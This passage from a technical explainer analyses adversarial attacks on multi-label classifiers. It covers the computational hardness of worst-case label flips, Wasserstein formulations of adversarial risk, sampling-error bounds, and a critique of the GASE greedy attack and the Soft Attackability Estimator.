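Alignment matters less when one label is much harder to flip than the other. Suppose the distances to the two boundaries are 1 and 3. Flipping both labels takes a perturbation of size 3 if the weight vectors point the same way and $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.16$ if they are perpendicular. The perturbation is only 5% larger in the perpendicular case, compared with 41% larger when both distances are 1.

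### Why the count is hard to compute

There are $2^m$ possible sets $T$. Yang and colleagues call the search through them NP-hard but don't prove it. If any NP-hard problem could be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, then so could every problem in the large class NP. Nobody knows of a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.

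For linear scores, the test for one set is easy. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, studied a single perturbation aimed at several classifiers. The geometry is the same, with classifiers in place of labels. The points where linear classifiers give a particular combination of answers form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Finding the nearest point of such a region is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

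Perdomo and Singer ran this exhaustive search against five linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. To make the classifiers' boundaries differ, they blanked out a random 75% of the pixels in each one's training data. Across 100 images that all five classified correctly, the best perturbation of $L_2$ size up to 2.3 fooled an average of 4.36 classifiers. An attack on the average of the five classifiers fooled 3.31, and the best attack designed for one of them fooled only that one.

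With five classifiers there are only 32 sets. Yang and colleagues' linear creepware classifier has 16 labels, so there are 65,536 sets per app, which would be tedious but possible to go through. Their Genbase classifier has 27 labels, which gives about 134 million sets per protein.

The method used for a fixed set still matters. One of the attacks by Song and colleagues, for example, turns every inequality into an equation, which can make the perturbation larger than necessary. In the two-label version of the example, flipping label 1 and keeping label 2 takes a perturbation of size 1. The equations also push label 2 to its boundary, which gives $(-1, -1)$ and a size of 1.414.

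Even for linear scores, there is probably no cleverer method that avoids going through the sets in general. The task is a version of the maximum feasible subsystem problem, which is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of linear inequalities that can't all hold at once. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) cites proofs that this problem is NP-hard and hard to approximate. The budget adds one more constraint, and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that it is NP-hard to fool as many linear classifiers as possible within an $L_2$ limit.

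Perdomo and Singer also give a hardness proof, but for a slightly different problem. They give each classifier a weight and ask whether some perturbation makes the weights of the fooled classifiers sum to exactly $B$. In the cases they construct for the proof, the attacker can fool any combination of classifiers, so fooling all of them trivially achieves the maximum total weight.

Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019) arrives at the same geometry from a model of political persuasion, where the problem is to find the half of a sphere that contains the most points from a given list. The attacker faces this problem when $x$ lies on every boundary at once. Each label then corresponds to one point, and the direction of the perturbation is the centre of the half-sphere.

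They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a half-sphere with more than 51% of the points, even when one with more than 99% exists. Getting half is easy because, for any direction, either its half-sphere or the opposite one contains at least half the points (barring points exactly on the dividing line). The problem stays hard if $x$ is moved very slightly to the correct side of every boundary, since a small enough margin leaves the best count unchanged.

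These results describe the hardest classifiers that can be constructed, and the problem may be much easier for a trained classifier. They also apply only when both the number of labels and the number of input dimensions grow. Perdomo and Singer's search takes polynomial time for a fixed number of classifiers. Hązła and colleagues note that it is enough to consider about $n^d$ half-spaces for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, which is manageable when $d$ is 2 but not when $d$ is 268,203.

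For linear scores, one quadratic program can check whether a perturbation can make all $m$ labels wrong at once, because there is only one set of labels to test. Perdomo and Singer show that an attacker can also find such a perturbation by minimising the sum of the scores that are still on the correct side, which is a convex problem.

Minimizing the sum of the scores can fail to produce the most errors at smaller budgets. In the three-label example with a budget of 1.1, the smallest possible sum comes from $r \approx (-0.778, -0.778)$. It leaves scores of 0.222, 0.222 and −0.089, so only label 3 is wrong, although two errors are possible. Moving labels 1 and 2 closer to their boundaries lowers the sum but adds no errors unless they cross.

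Neural networks also make each test hard. Their decision boundaries are curved, so the regions are generally not convex, and a search can get stuck at a perturbation that no small change improves. In their theory, Yang and colleagues avoid this by replacing each score with a linear approximation around $x$, which makes the test a quadratic program again. The result is exact for linear scores but approximate for a network.

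An exact test is hard even for one label. Units in a ReLU network pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. The Reluplex paper proved that checking the robustness of such networks is NP-complete, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Exact verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and can take exponential time.

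*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is still NP-hard for ReLU networks only four units wide. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that the hard cases don't depend on delicately chosen weights. The problem remains hard when every weight and bias receives its own random perturbation, a noise model described in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026).

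### Why zero is simpler

To prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the output, it is enough to check each of the $m$ labels separately. The output changes if and only if at least one label flips, so the worst-case change count $F(x)$ is 0 exactly when no single label can flip. For the creepware classifier, this takes 16 checks per app instead of the 65,536 needed to check every set of labels.

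The check on each label must allow the other labels to change. If the boundaries of two labels coincide, no perturbation can flip one without the other. A check that required the other label to stay fixed would then wrongly pass both as robust, even though a perturbation of size 1 could flip them together.

For linear scores, the checks only require comparing the budget with the smallest distance $|h_j(x)|/\|w_j\|$. All three distances in the example are 1, so the output is fixed for every $L_2$ budget below 1. For a neural network, each check is still hard to do exactly, but a certificate only needs a proof that the label can't flip, and a conservative approximation can provide one.

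The error count $C^*(x)$ is 0 only if every label is also correct before any perturbation. When the count is above 0, checking each label separately is not enough to determine it. In the example, with a budget of exactly 1, any of the three labels can flip, but only one at a time.

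## From one input to the distribution of legal inputs

To get from the worst-case error count $C^*(x)$ at one input to the attackability of a classifier, we average the counts over legal inputs.

### An average of worst cases

Let $\ell(h(x), y)$ be the loss on an input $x$ with true labels $y$. The adversarial risk of the classifier $h$ is

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(h(x+r),\,y)\Big],$$

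where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs drawn from $P$. If the loss is the number of wrong labels, the expression in brackets is $C^*(x)$. Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so in practice an assessor draws $n$ inputs and computes

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C^*(x_i).$$

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, call these two quantities the adversarial expected risk and the adversarial empirical risk.

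The maximum is inside the expectation because the attacker sees each input before choosing a perturbation for it. If the maximum were outside, the attacker would have to add the same perturbation to every input. The attacker in Frank (2024), *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, sees each input and also knows its true label and the classifier.

The difference can be large. For example, a classifier might have a single label with score $h(x) = x$. Half the inputs are at 0.5, where the label applies, and half are at −0.5, where it doesn't, so the classifier makes no errors before the attack. With a budget of 1, an attacker who chooses a perturbation for each input can make the classifier wrong every time. An attacker who must use the same perturbation for every input can make it wrong at most half the time, because moving one group across the boundary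 moves the other further from it. A perturbation drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 causes an error 25% of the time.

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) shows that adding random noise of a fixed kind amounts to replacing $P$ with a blurred version of itself. The resulting risk is the ordinary risk on the blurred inputs, so random noise is not really an attack in this sense.

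For a binary classifier, Bungert and colleagues also split the adversarial risk into the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. If a classifier gets 2% of inputs wrong and classifies another 3% correctly but too close to the boundary, its adversarial risk is 5%. If the same classifier moves to a setting where its error rate is still 2% but the share of correct inputs too close to the boundary is 20%, its risk rises to 22%.

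With several labels, the sum of these risks over the labels is only an upper bound on the average of $C^*(x)$, because it includes flips that the attacker can't make together. In the three-label example, with an $L_2$ budget of 1, the sum at the input is 3 but $C^*(x)$ is 1.

The choice of loss also affects how classifiers rank in the worst case. For classifiers that give a single answer, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a worst-case loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error rate only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error indicator, plus a constant that may depend on the true label. Cross-entropy, a common training loss, does not have this form, and a classifier that no attack can fool may have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one that attacks can fool almost every time.

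The theorems of Yang and colleagues use a different loss, the $L_2$ distance between the true labels and the scores. For a single label whose true value is 1, a score of 3 has a loss of 2 and a score of −0.1 has a loss of 1.1, yet only the second score gives the wrong prediction. A risk computed with this loss therefore doesn't measure how many labels an attacker can flip.

### Definition 1 and the cost of moving probability

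Yang and colleagues define the risk of the whole classifier in their Definition 1:

$$R_{P'}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{(x',y)\sim P',\ W(P,P')\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(h(x'),\,y)\Big].$$

Here $P'$ is the distribution of perturbed inputs and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The formula takes a maximum at each input, but the limit applies to the distance between distributions, and it is not obvious how the pointwise maximum relates to this limit.

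The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If we think of a distribution as piles of sand, a transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. Each version of the distance uses the plan that makes it smallest. $W_1$ is the average distance the sand travels, and $W_\infty$ is the longest distance any of it travels. For $p$ between 1 and infinity, $W_p$ is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distance travelled, which gives more weight to long distances as $p$ grows.

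For example, if 100 inputs are at the same point and one of them moves a distance of 50, the new distribution is at a $W_1$ distance of 0.5 from the old one, a $W_2$ distance of 5 and a $W_\infty$ distance of 50.

If $W$ means $W_1$, Definition 1 taken literally fails because it gives the same risk for every positive $\varepsilon$. A distribution $P'$ can place a tiny share of its probability on any input, however remote, and still be within $\varepsilon$ of $P$, so every possible $x'$ would be available at every $x$.

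Yang and colleagues clearly intend the limit to apply to each input separately, because they say that adding up $C^*(x_i)$ over the sample gives the empirical risk. The sum has to be divided by $n$ to match the factor $1/n in their definition. If an attacker can make two labels wrong on each of 193 apps, the sum is 386 but the average is 2, and testing twice as many apps would double only the sum. Their experiments report averages.

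Definition 1 has three workable readings:

- The attacker can move each input by at most $\varepsilon$.
- The attacker can replace $P$ with any distribution within a $W_\infty$ distance of $\varepsilon$. As Frank (2025) puts it in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, this means moving points by at most $\varepsilon$.
- The attacker can replace $P$ with any distribution within a $W_1$ distance of $\varepsilon$. Inputs move by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, so some can move much further if others stay where they are.

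All three assume that each input keeps its true labels. Definition 1 keeps $y$ fixed, but the distance that Yang and colleagues use in their theorems also allows labels to change. Switching one true label from −1 to +1 counts as a distance of 2. With a $W_1$ limit of 0.5, the attacker could therefore switch one true label on a quarter of the inputs without perturbing any input.

### From points to distributions

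Tu and colleagues connect the limit on each input to a limit on the distribution by constructing a distribution $P'$. They move every input to the worst point within its budget and leave its label unchanged. The classifier's ordinary risk on $P'$ equals its adversarial risk on $P$. No input moves further than $\varepsilon$, so $P'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ in every $W_p$ distance, including $W_1$. The adversarial risk on $P$ therefore can't exceed the highest ordinary risk in the $W_1$ ball, the set of distributions within $W_1$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$.

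They bound the risk over the whole ball because the worst points depend on the classifier, whereas standard learning theory assumes a fixed distribution. Yang and colleagues build their proof on this result. However, the inequality holds in only one direction, so it justifies an upper bound on the adversarial risk but does not make the $W_1$ risk a measure of what an attacker can do with a fixed budget per input.

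Pydi and Jog (2022) prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the two risks are equal under mild conditions when the distance is $W_\infty$. If a distribution is within a $W_\infty$ distance of $\varepsilon$ from $P$, some transport plan turns $P$ into it without moving any input further than $\varepsilon$. Each input's loss is then at most its worst-case loss, so the risk can't exceed the average of the worst-case losses. The distribution that Tu and colleagues construct reaches this average.

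Most of the difficulty is in making sure that the average exists. Averages are defined only for measurable functions, which are regular enough to be averaged, and taking the maximum over a ball can turn a measurable function into one that isn't. Pydi and Jog show that when inputs are lists of numbers, it is enough for the loss to be Lebesgue measurable, which holds for any classifier likely to be used in practice.

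Their theorem allows any finite set of labels, so it also covers multi-label classifiers. Each of the $2^m$ label vectors can be treated as one label, with the number of wrong entries as the loss. If the scores are continuous and a score of exactly 0 counts as wrong, the theorem also implies that an attacker can achieve the worst case with a rule that assigns one perturbation to each input.

### How much the choice of ball matters

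Suppose the classifier labels every legal input correctly, each input is at distance 2 from the decision boundary, and $\varepsilon = 1$. Under the first two readings, each input can move by at most 1, so none can reach the boundary and the risk is 0. Under a $W_1$ limit, the attacker can move half the probability a distance of 2 and leave the other half in place. The average movement is then 1, which is within the limit, and the classifier is wrong half the time.

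With a $W_p$ limit, the attacker can make the classifier wrong on a share $s$ of the inputs as long as $s \times 2^p \le 1$. The risk is therefore $2^{-p}$, which is a half for $W_1$, a quarter for $W_2$ and about 0.001 for $W_{10}$, and approaches 0 as $p$ grows.

When some inputs are closer to an error than others, the attacker should move the closest ones first. If the remaining budget is too small to move all of the last input's probability, the attacker may move only part of it. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that this greedy method gives the exact $W_1$ error rate for a finite set of inputs.

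*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives an equivalent description that replaces the limit with a penalty. The attacker can move each input any distance, but the movement is penalized. In the example above, the right penalty is one half per unit of distance, so the penalty for an error at distance 2 exactly equals the gain from it.

With several labels, the attacker also chooses how many errors to cause at each input. Suppose that every legal input requires the same perturbation sizes as the three-label example, which are 1 for one error, 1.054 for two and 1.414 for three. If each input can move by at most 1, the attacker can cause one error at every input, so the risk is 1. Under a $W_1$ limit of 1, the attacker does best by causing three errors at a time, because this gives the most errors per unit of distance. The attacker moves 71% of the inputs by 1.414 and leaves the rest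 unchanged, for a risk of 2.12. When the limit is 0.5, the risk is 0 under the per-input limit and 1.06 under the $W_1$ limit.

Le and colleagues measured the gap on three trained image classifiers, one per dataset. They used the same $\varepsilon$ for all three distances, with an $L_\infty$ size of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks.

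| Dataset | No attack | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier looks moderately robust in the $W_\infty$ column but nearly useless in the $W_1$ column, so "a Wasserstein radius of 8/255" is hard to interpret unless the report specifies which Wasserstein distance was used.

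With some losses, the risk over the ball can be infinite. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes $W_p$ distances with $p$ below 2 for this reason, because squared loss grows faster than the $p$-th power of the distance an input moves. The number of wrong labels never exceeds $m$, so its risk over the ball is always finite.

As Yang and colleagues first describe it, attackability involves a limit on the size of each perturbation, so the budget should apply to each input. A $W_1$ ball instead suits an attacker who has a limited total budget and can concentrate it on the weakest inputs.

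### Why non-attackability needs legal inputs

No classifier can be non-attackable at every conceivable input unless it always gives the same output.

A straight line between two inputs with different outputs can be divided into steps no longer than $\varepsilon$. Because the outputs at the two ends of the line differ, the output must change across at least one step. The ends of that step are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, so an attacker who starts at one can reach the other and change the output. This argument holds for every positive budget and every classifier whose output varies, however well trained.

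The argument requires every point on the line to be a possible input, as with images whose pixels can take any value between 0 and 1. More generally, it works on any connected space (one that isn't split into separate pieces), because a chain of short steps then links any two points. It can also work on discrete inputs, such as the zero-one strings in Genbase, the protein dataset, where a chain of single flips, each with an $L_2$ size of 1, links any two strings. Every classifier whose output varies is therefore attackable at some string if the budget is at least 1. A smaller budget allows no valid perturbation, so every classifier is trivially non-attackable.

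If a photograph of a dog is gradually blended into a photograph of a kitchen, the classifier's output might change at a blend that nobody would ever submit. An attack that starts from that blend does no harm, so a claim of non-attackability has to refer to a set of legal inputs. There can be gaps between these inputs where the output can change.

If a classifier's output is constant within $\varepsilon$ of each of two inputs, and the two outputs differ, then the $\varepsilon$-balls around the inputs can't overlap, so the inputs must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Pydi and Jog make a similar point about two classes, that the adversarial risk can be zero only if the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

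In the multi-label case, the requirement applies to every pair of legal inputs whose true labels differ, even by one label. Suppose two photographs of a street are identical except that the first contains a distant bicycle, and an attacker can cover the bicycle with a patch of any content. The attacker can then turn the first photograph into the second. No classifier can have zero risk on both, because if it predicts "bicycle" for the second photograph, it is wrong when that photograph is unperturbed, and if it doesn't, it is wrong when the attacker has made that photograph from the first.

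### What the distribution leaves out

The risk is an average over $P$, so it depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose 1% of the images uploaded to a site contain an advertisement, and a spammer can remove the "advertisement" label from all of them but can't change any other label. The average is 0.01 wrong labels per image over all uploads, but 1 over the images that contain an advertisement. If the concern is spam, $P$ should be the distribution of images that contain an advertisement.

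Data collection can also leave out the inputs that matter most. For instance, Yang and colleagues used creepware apps that a security company's mobile antivirus service had intercepted. Apps that escaped the service are missing, and their makers may be the best at evasion.

A classifier may also receive inputs from a new source, with distribution $Q$ instead of $P$. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) extend their work on adversarial risk to this problem. Their example is a device that engineers design using simulated data and then use in the real world. If $Q$ is close to $P$, the adversarial risk on $P$ still gives some information about the risk on $Q$.

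Suppose $Q$ is within a $W_1$ distance of $\mu$ from $P$, with the true labels attached to the inputs as before, and choose any distance $R$. At most a share $\mu/R$ of the probability can move further than $R$, since otherwise the average movement would exceed $\mu$. The inputs that move less have no more errors than the worst case at budget $R$, and the others have at most $m$. Therefore

$$\text{average errors on } Q \ \le\ \text{adversarial risk on } P \text{ at budget } R \ +\ \frac{m\mu}{R}.$$

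For 16 labels, $\mu = 0.05$ and $R = 1$, the last term is 0.8 labels. A larger $R$ reduces this term but increases the adversarial risk, so the bound is useful only for small shifts. The bound also requires an estimate of $\mu$, which the assessor can't get without data from the new source.

The framework does not cover an attacker who builds an input from scratch. The budget limits how far a perturbed input can be from a legal one, but someone who writes a new surveillance app has no original to stay close to. They can try any design that works and keep the one that the classifier gives the most harmless labels. Even a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the output at any legal input would not rule out this attack.

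### Summarising a test set

The mean is only one way to summarise the values of $C^*(x_i)$ across the test inputs. The table adds a third classifier to the earlier pair with equal risk. All three predict every label correctly before the attack.

| Labels the attacker can flip | Mean count | Share of inputs attackable | Mean count in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on a tenth of inputs, none on the rest | 1 | 10% | 10 |
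| 2 on half of inputs, none on the rest | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 on every input | 1 | 100% | 1 |

An assessor who scores only whether any label is wrong gets the share of attackable inputs. Campi and colleagues define adversarial risk this way, as the probability that some permitted change causes a misprediction. The worst tenth of inputs matters more if the harm comes from a few inputs that fail badly. In finance, the average over the worst part of a distribution is called conditional value-at-risk. Ho-Nguyen and Wright relate this kind of average to the $W_1$ error rate. For larger values of $\varepsilon$, the classifier that minimises this error rate also maximises the average distance to an error among some fraction of the inputs closest to an error.

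An assessor learns more from the mean and the share together than from either alone. Dividing the mean by the share gives the average damage on the inputs where an attack works, which is 10, 2 and 1 labels in the table.

All of these figures come with sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality limits it without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. For $n$ independent values between 0 and $m$, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2/m^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

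$$t = m\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

Yang and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset for testing, which is about 193 of the creepware apps. With 16 labels, $t$ is about 1.6. A measured average of 4 wrong labels would therefore be consistent with a true risk anywhere between 2.4 and 5.6. The same calculation for their other datasets gives very different margins:

| Dataset | Labels | Test inputs | 95% margin, in labels |
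|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | 16 | 193 | 1.6 |
| Genbase | 27 | 132 | 3.2 |
| VOC2012 | 20 | 3,425 | 0.46 |
| Planet (satellite images) | 17 | 8,096 | 0.26 |

By Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the creepware margin to 0.1 would take about 47,000 apps. The inequality is conservative because it allows for extreme cases, such as a classifier that loses all 16 labels on half its inputs and none on the rest. If the counts have a standard deviation of 2, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.28 for 193 apps. For the share of attackable apps, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 10 percentage points, since each app contributes either 0 or 1. The worst tenth is the least reliable summary because it is based on only 19 apps.

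An assessor can compare two classifiers on the same test inputs more precisely by taking the difference in counts at each input and averaging the differences. Some inputs are easy to attack for either classifier, and subtraction removes much of this shared variation.

These calculations assume that the test inputs are independent draws from $P$ and that the developers didn't use them to build the classifier. Versions of the same app are not independent, so a test set with many of them carries less information than an equal number of independent inputs. Training inputs violate the second assumption, so bounds based on them need extra terms for the complexity of the classifier.

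Even a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the output for any of the 193 test apps leaves some doubt about $P$. If 1.5% of all legal apps were attackable, a random sample of 193 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

The margins also rest on the assumption that each $C^*(x_i)$ is exact. If a search finds only two of the four labels that an attacker could flip at each input, the estimate will be too low by two labels, no matter how many inputs the assessor tests.

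## Estimating attackability by attacking the classifier

$C^*(x)$ is the largest number of labels that any perturbation within the budget can leave wrong, so an attacker who finds such a perturbation that leaves four labels wrong has proved that $C^*(x)$ is at least 4. The bound holds however the attacker found the perturbation, even by trying random noise, though random noise usually flips very few labels.

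Averaging these counts over a test set gives a lower bound on the empirical risk $\hat R(h)$, and Hoeffding's inequality extends the bound to the true risk. If an attack leaves an average of 4 labels wrong per app on a test set of 193 creepware apps, the true risk is at least 2.6 with 95% confidence. This holds even if the attack is weak. An assessor can run several attacks on each input and keep the highest count.

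The bound holds only if the assessor measures $r$ from the original input and counts the labels that are wrong at $x + r$, which may differ from those the attack targeted.

### Greedy Attack Space Expansion

Yang and colleagues estimate $C^*(x)$ with a method they call Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE), which adds labels to the attacked set one at a time:

1. Start with an empty set $S$ of attacked labels and $r = 0$.
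2. For each label outside $S$, divide the margin by the size of the gradient: $|y_j h_j(x+r)| \,/\, \|\nabla h_j(x+r)\|$.
3. Add the label with the lowest ratio to $S$, choosing at random among the lowest.
4. Run a targeted attack on all the labels in $S$ together, and replace $r$ with the perturbation it finds.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $r$ reaches the budget or $S$ contains every label.

The estimate is the size of $S$. Step 4 can use any targeted attack. Yang and colleagues mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along a gradient and moves the perturbation back into the permitted region whenever it leaves.

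The ratio in step 2 saves most of the computation. A plain greedy search would instead run a trial attack for every candidate label and keep the cheapest. With 20 labels, adding five takes $20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 90$ trial attacks, plus four to update the perturbation between rounds, or 94 in all. Yang and colleagues put the cost of GASE at $k - 1$ attacks for $k$ labels, which is four here. (The loop as they print it also attacks after adding the fifth label, which makes five.)

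For a linear score, the ratio is the distance from the current point to the label's decision boundary. Yang and colleagues state in a lemma that the extra perturbation needed to add a label is proportional to this ratio, but their proof drops the requirement that the earlier labels stay flipped. In the three-label example, after the attacker has flipped label 1, the ratio for label 3 is 0.2, and adding that label lengthens the perturbation by 0.054. The ratio for label 2 is then 0.667, and adding it lengthens the perturbation by another 0.360. The increase is 27% of the ratio for label 3 and 54% for label 2, so it is not proportional to the ratio. If two boundaries face opposite ways, the ratio is finite even though no perturbation can flip both labels.

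For a neural network, the ranking also depends on which score goes into the ratio. Yang and colleagues specify the probability output. Suppose a network computes a raw score $z$, converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, and assigns the label when the probability is above 0.5. For positive $z$, the ratio is $\sinh(z)/\|\nabla z\|$ when computed from the probability's distance to 0.5, and $z/\|\nabla z\|$ when computed from the raw score. At $z = 6.9$, a probability of 0.999, the numerator is about 500 instead of 6.9. Using probabilities therefore moves confident labels far down the ranking, even those that a small perturbation could flip because their gradients are steep.

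Some independent evidence suggests that small margins are a useful guide. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel measured how often an attack could add each absent label for two image classifiers, each trained separately on COCO and on NUS-WIDE, another photograph collection. In three of the four cases, labels with higher initial confidence, and so smaller margins, were easier to add, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.76. In the fourth, the correlation was −0.05, but that classifier gave every absent label very low confidence, so the differences between labels carried little information.

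### Two small examples

With a budget of 1.1, the attacker in the three-label example can flip labels 1 and 3 together, so $C^*(x) = 2$. All three labels start with a ratio of 1, so GASE chooses at random which label to start with.

If GASE chooses label 2 first, the perturbation is $(0, -1)$ and the ratios become 1 for label 1 and 0.4 for label 3. GASE then adds label 3, but flipping labels 2 and 3 together takes a perturbation of size 1.118, which is over the budget, so the search finds only one flip. If it starts with label 1 or label 3, it picks the other one next and finds both flips. One run in three therefore gives the wrong answer. Plain greedy search has the same problem, because it starts from the same three-way tie and never removes a label it has added.

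Running GASE again would probably fix this case, but repetition doesn't always help. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and 16 labels all apply. Label 1 has score $0.9 - x$, and the other fifteen have score $1 + x$. Moving right by 0.9 flips label 1, and moving left by 1 flips the other fifteen. With a budget of 1, $C^*(x) = 15$. GASE picks label 1 first because its boundary is nearest, then can't add any others, so it finds only one flip. If it always takes the lowest ratio, rerunning it gives the same answer.

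### The label that breaks the budget

The printed version of GASE has a different problem. Its loop checks the size of the perturbation before adding a label, but not after. With a budget of 1.1 and starting from label 2, the perturbation has size 1, so the loop continues and adds label 3. The perturbation now has size 1.118, which is over the budget, but the loop stops and returns both labels. The count of two happens to be correct, but no perturbation within the budget flips both of these labels.

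Starting from label 1, the printed loop returns all three labels, although the true maximum is two. With a budget of 0.5, it returns one label even though none can flip. The estimate can therefore exceed $C^*(x)$, so it is no longer a lower bound.

Yang and colleagues define their estimate as the average size of $S$ but describe their plotted results as the average number of flipped labels, so it is unclear whether the published curves include the extra label. If they do, the error is at most one label per input, as long as the targeted attack succeeds in every earlier round. An error of one label is small for a count of 10 but large for a count of 1.

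An assessor can avoid the problem by using the last perturbation that is within the budget and counting every label that is wrong under it. This count also includes labels that flip as a side effect. The ratio uses the absolute value of the margin, so a label that is already far on the wrong side appears hard to flip, and GASE may never add it to $S$.

### The claimed one-quarter guarantee

If a search always found at least a quarter of the labels that can flip, four times its count would be an upper bound on $C^*(x)$. Yang and colleagues prove a lemma that sounds like this, but it concerns a different quantity,

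$$\psi(S) = |S| - g(S),$$

where $g(S)$ is the squared $L_2$ size of the perturbation. They claim that a randomised greedy search reaches at least a quarter of the highest possible $\psi$.

Even if this were true, it would imply little about the number of flips. Suppose 16 labels have perpendicular boundaries, each at distance 1. Flipping any $k$ of them takes a perturbation of squared size $k$, so $\psi$ is 0 for every set, including the empty one. A search that flips no labels would therefore satisfy the guarantee, even though an attacker with a budget of 4 can flip all 16. The value of $\psi$ also depends on units, because doubling the scale of the inputs multiplies $g(S)$ by four and leaves $|S|$ unchanged.

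The printed definition of $g(S)$ minimizes the squared size of the perturbation over all subsets of $S$. If every label starts out correct by a sufficient margin, the minimum is reached by flipping none of them, so $g(S)$ is always 0. The argument makes sense only if $g(S)$ is the smallest squared size of a perturbation that flips every label in $S$.

With that reading, the proof requires $g$ to be supermodular, meaning that adding a label to a larger set always increases $g$ at least as much as adding it to a smaller one. Labels 1 and 3 in the example violate this condition. The value of $g$ is 1 for each label alone, so it should be at least 2 for both together, but it is 1.11. The earlier formula for two labels at distance 1 gives a joint value below 2 whenever the angle between their weight vectors is less than 90°. The condition fails for exactly the labels that are easy to flip together,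 and Yang and colleagues say that GASE benefits from such labels.

They derive supermodularity from the fact that the squared size is a convex function of the variables that mark which labels to flip, but convexity doesn't imply supermodularity. For example, $(b_1 - b_2)^2$ is convex, but when each variable is 0 or 1, it equals 1 if exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it isn't supermodular. The theorem they cite for this step is about weak submodularity, a looser property.

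If GASE always takes the lowest ratio, the example with 16 labels on a line contradicts the guarantee. GASE finds a set with $\psi = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. The fifteen labels on the other side have $\psi = 15 - 1 = 14$, and a quarter of that is 3.5. GASE may still work well on real classifiers, but its count can only be a lower bound.

### The 2021 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested GASE on four datasets. They attacked linear support vector machines trained on Creepware and Genbase, and Inception-V3, a deep image network, trained on VOC2012 and Planet. They compared it with four other ways of choosing labels:

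- **Plain greedy search** runs a trial attack for every candidate.
- **Random search** adds labels in random order.
- **Oblivious search** measures the cost of flipping each label alone, with the others held fixed, and then takes the cheapest ones as a set.
- **Loss-guided search** has no target labels and moves the input in the direction that increases the total loss fastest.

GASE and plain greedy search flipped the most labels on every dataset, and their lead over the other methods was largest at small budgets. GASE did about as well as plain greedy search, and sometimes better, with a fraction of the computation. The methods ranked in the same order on ResNet-50, another image network.

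Oblivious search does not account for how labels combine. In the three-label example, flipping any one label takes a perturbation of size 1, so the search cannot single out labels 1 and 3, the only pair that can be flipped together within a budget of 1.1. Holding the other labels fixed makes the search worse, because labels with the same boundary can only flip together and so appear impossible to attack.

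Yang and colleagues say that loss-guided search did badly because it pushes labels that were wrong from the start even further from the boundary. That can't be the whole explanation, because this comparison used only inputs on which every label started out correct. But the search can do the same to labels that flip during the attack. With cross-entropy loss on raw scores, the weight on a label's gradient is $1/(1 + e^{y_j z_j})$, which is 0.95 for a label that is wrong by 3 and 0.05 for one that is still right by 3. The search therefore mostly pushes labels that it has already flipped.

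These experiments show that GASE beats simpler searches, but not how close it gets to $C^*(x)$, because Yang and colleagues never compared its results with exact values. They could have done so for a sample of creepware apps, where an exhaustive search is feasible.

### A score that needs no budget

In their second paper, Yang and colleagues propose the Soft Attackability Estimator (SAE), which uses only the scores and gradients at the unperturbed input. For a unit direction $u$, a linear approximation says that label $j$ flips after a distance of $-h_j(x)/(u^\top \nabla h_j(x))$, if this is positive. SAE adds up the reciprocals of these distances, so that nearby boundaries count for more, and takes the direction with the highest total:

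$$\phi(x) = \max_{\|u\| = 1} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\left\{\frac{-u^\top \nabla h_j(x)}{h_j(x)},\ 0\right\}.$$

The true labels don't appear in this formula, so SAE measures how easily the output changes, whether or not it was correct.

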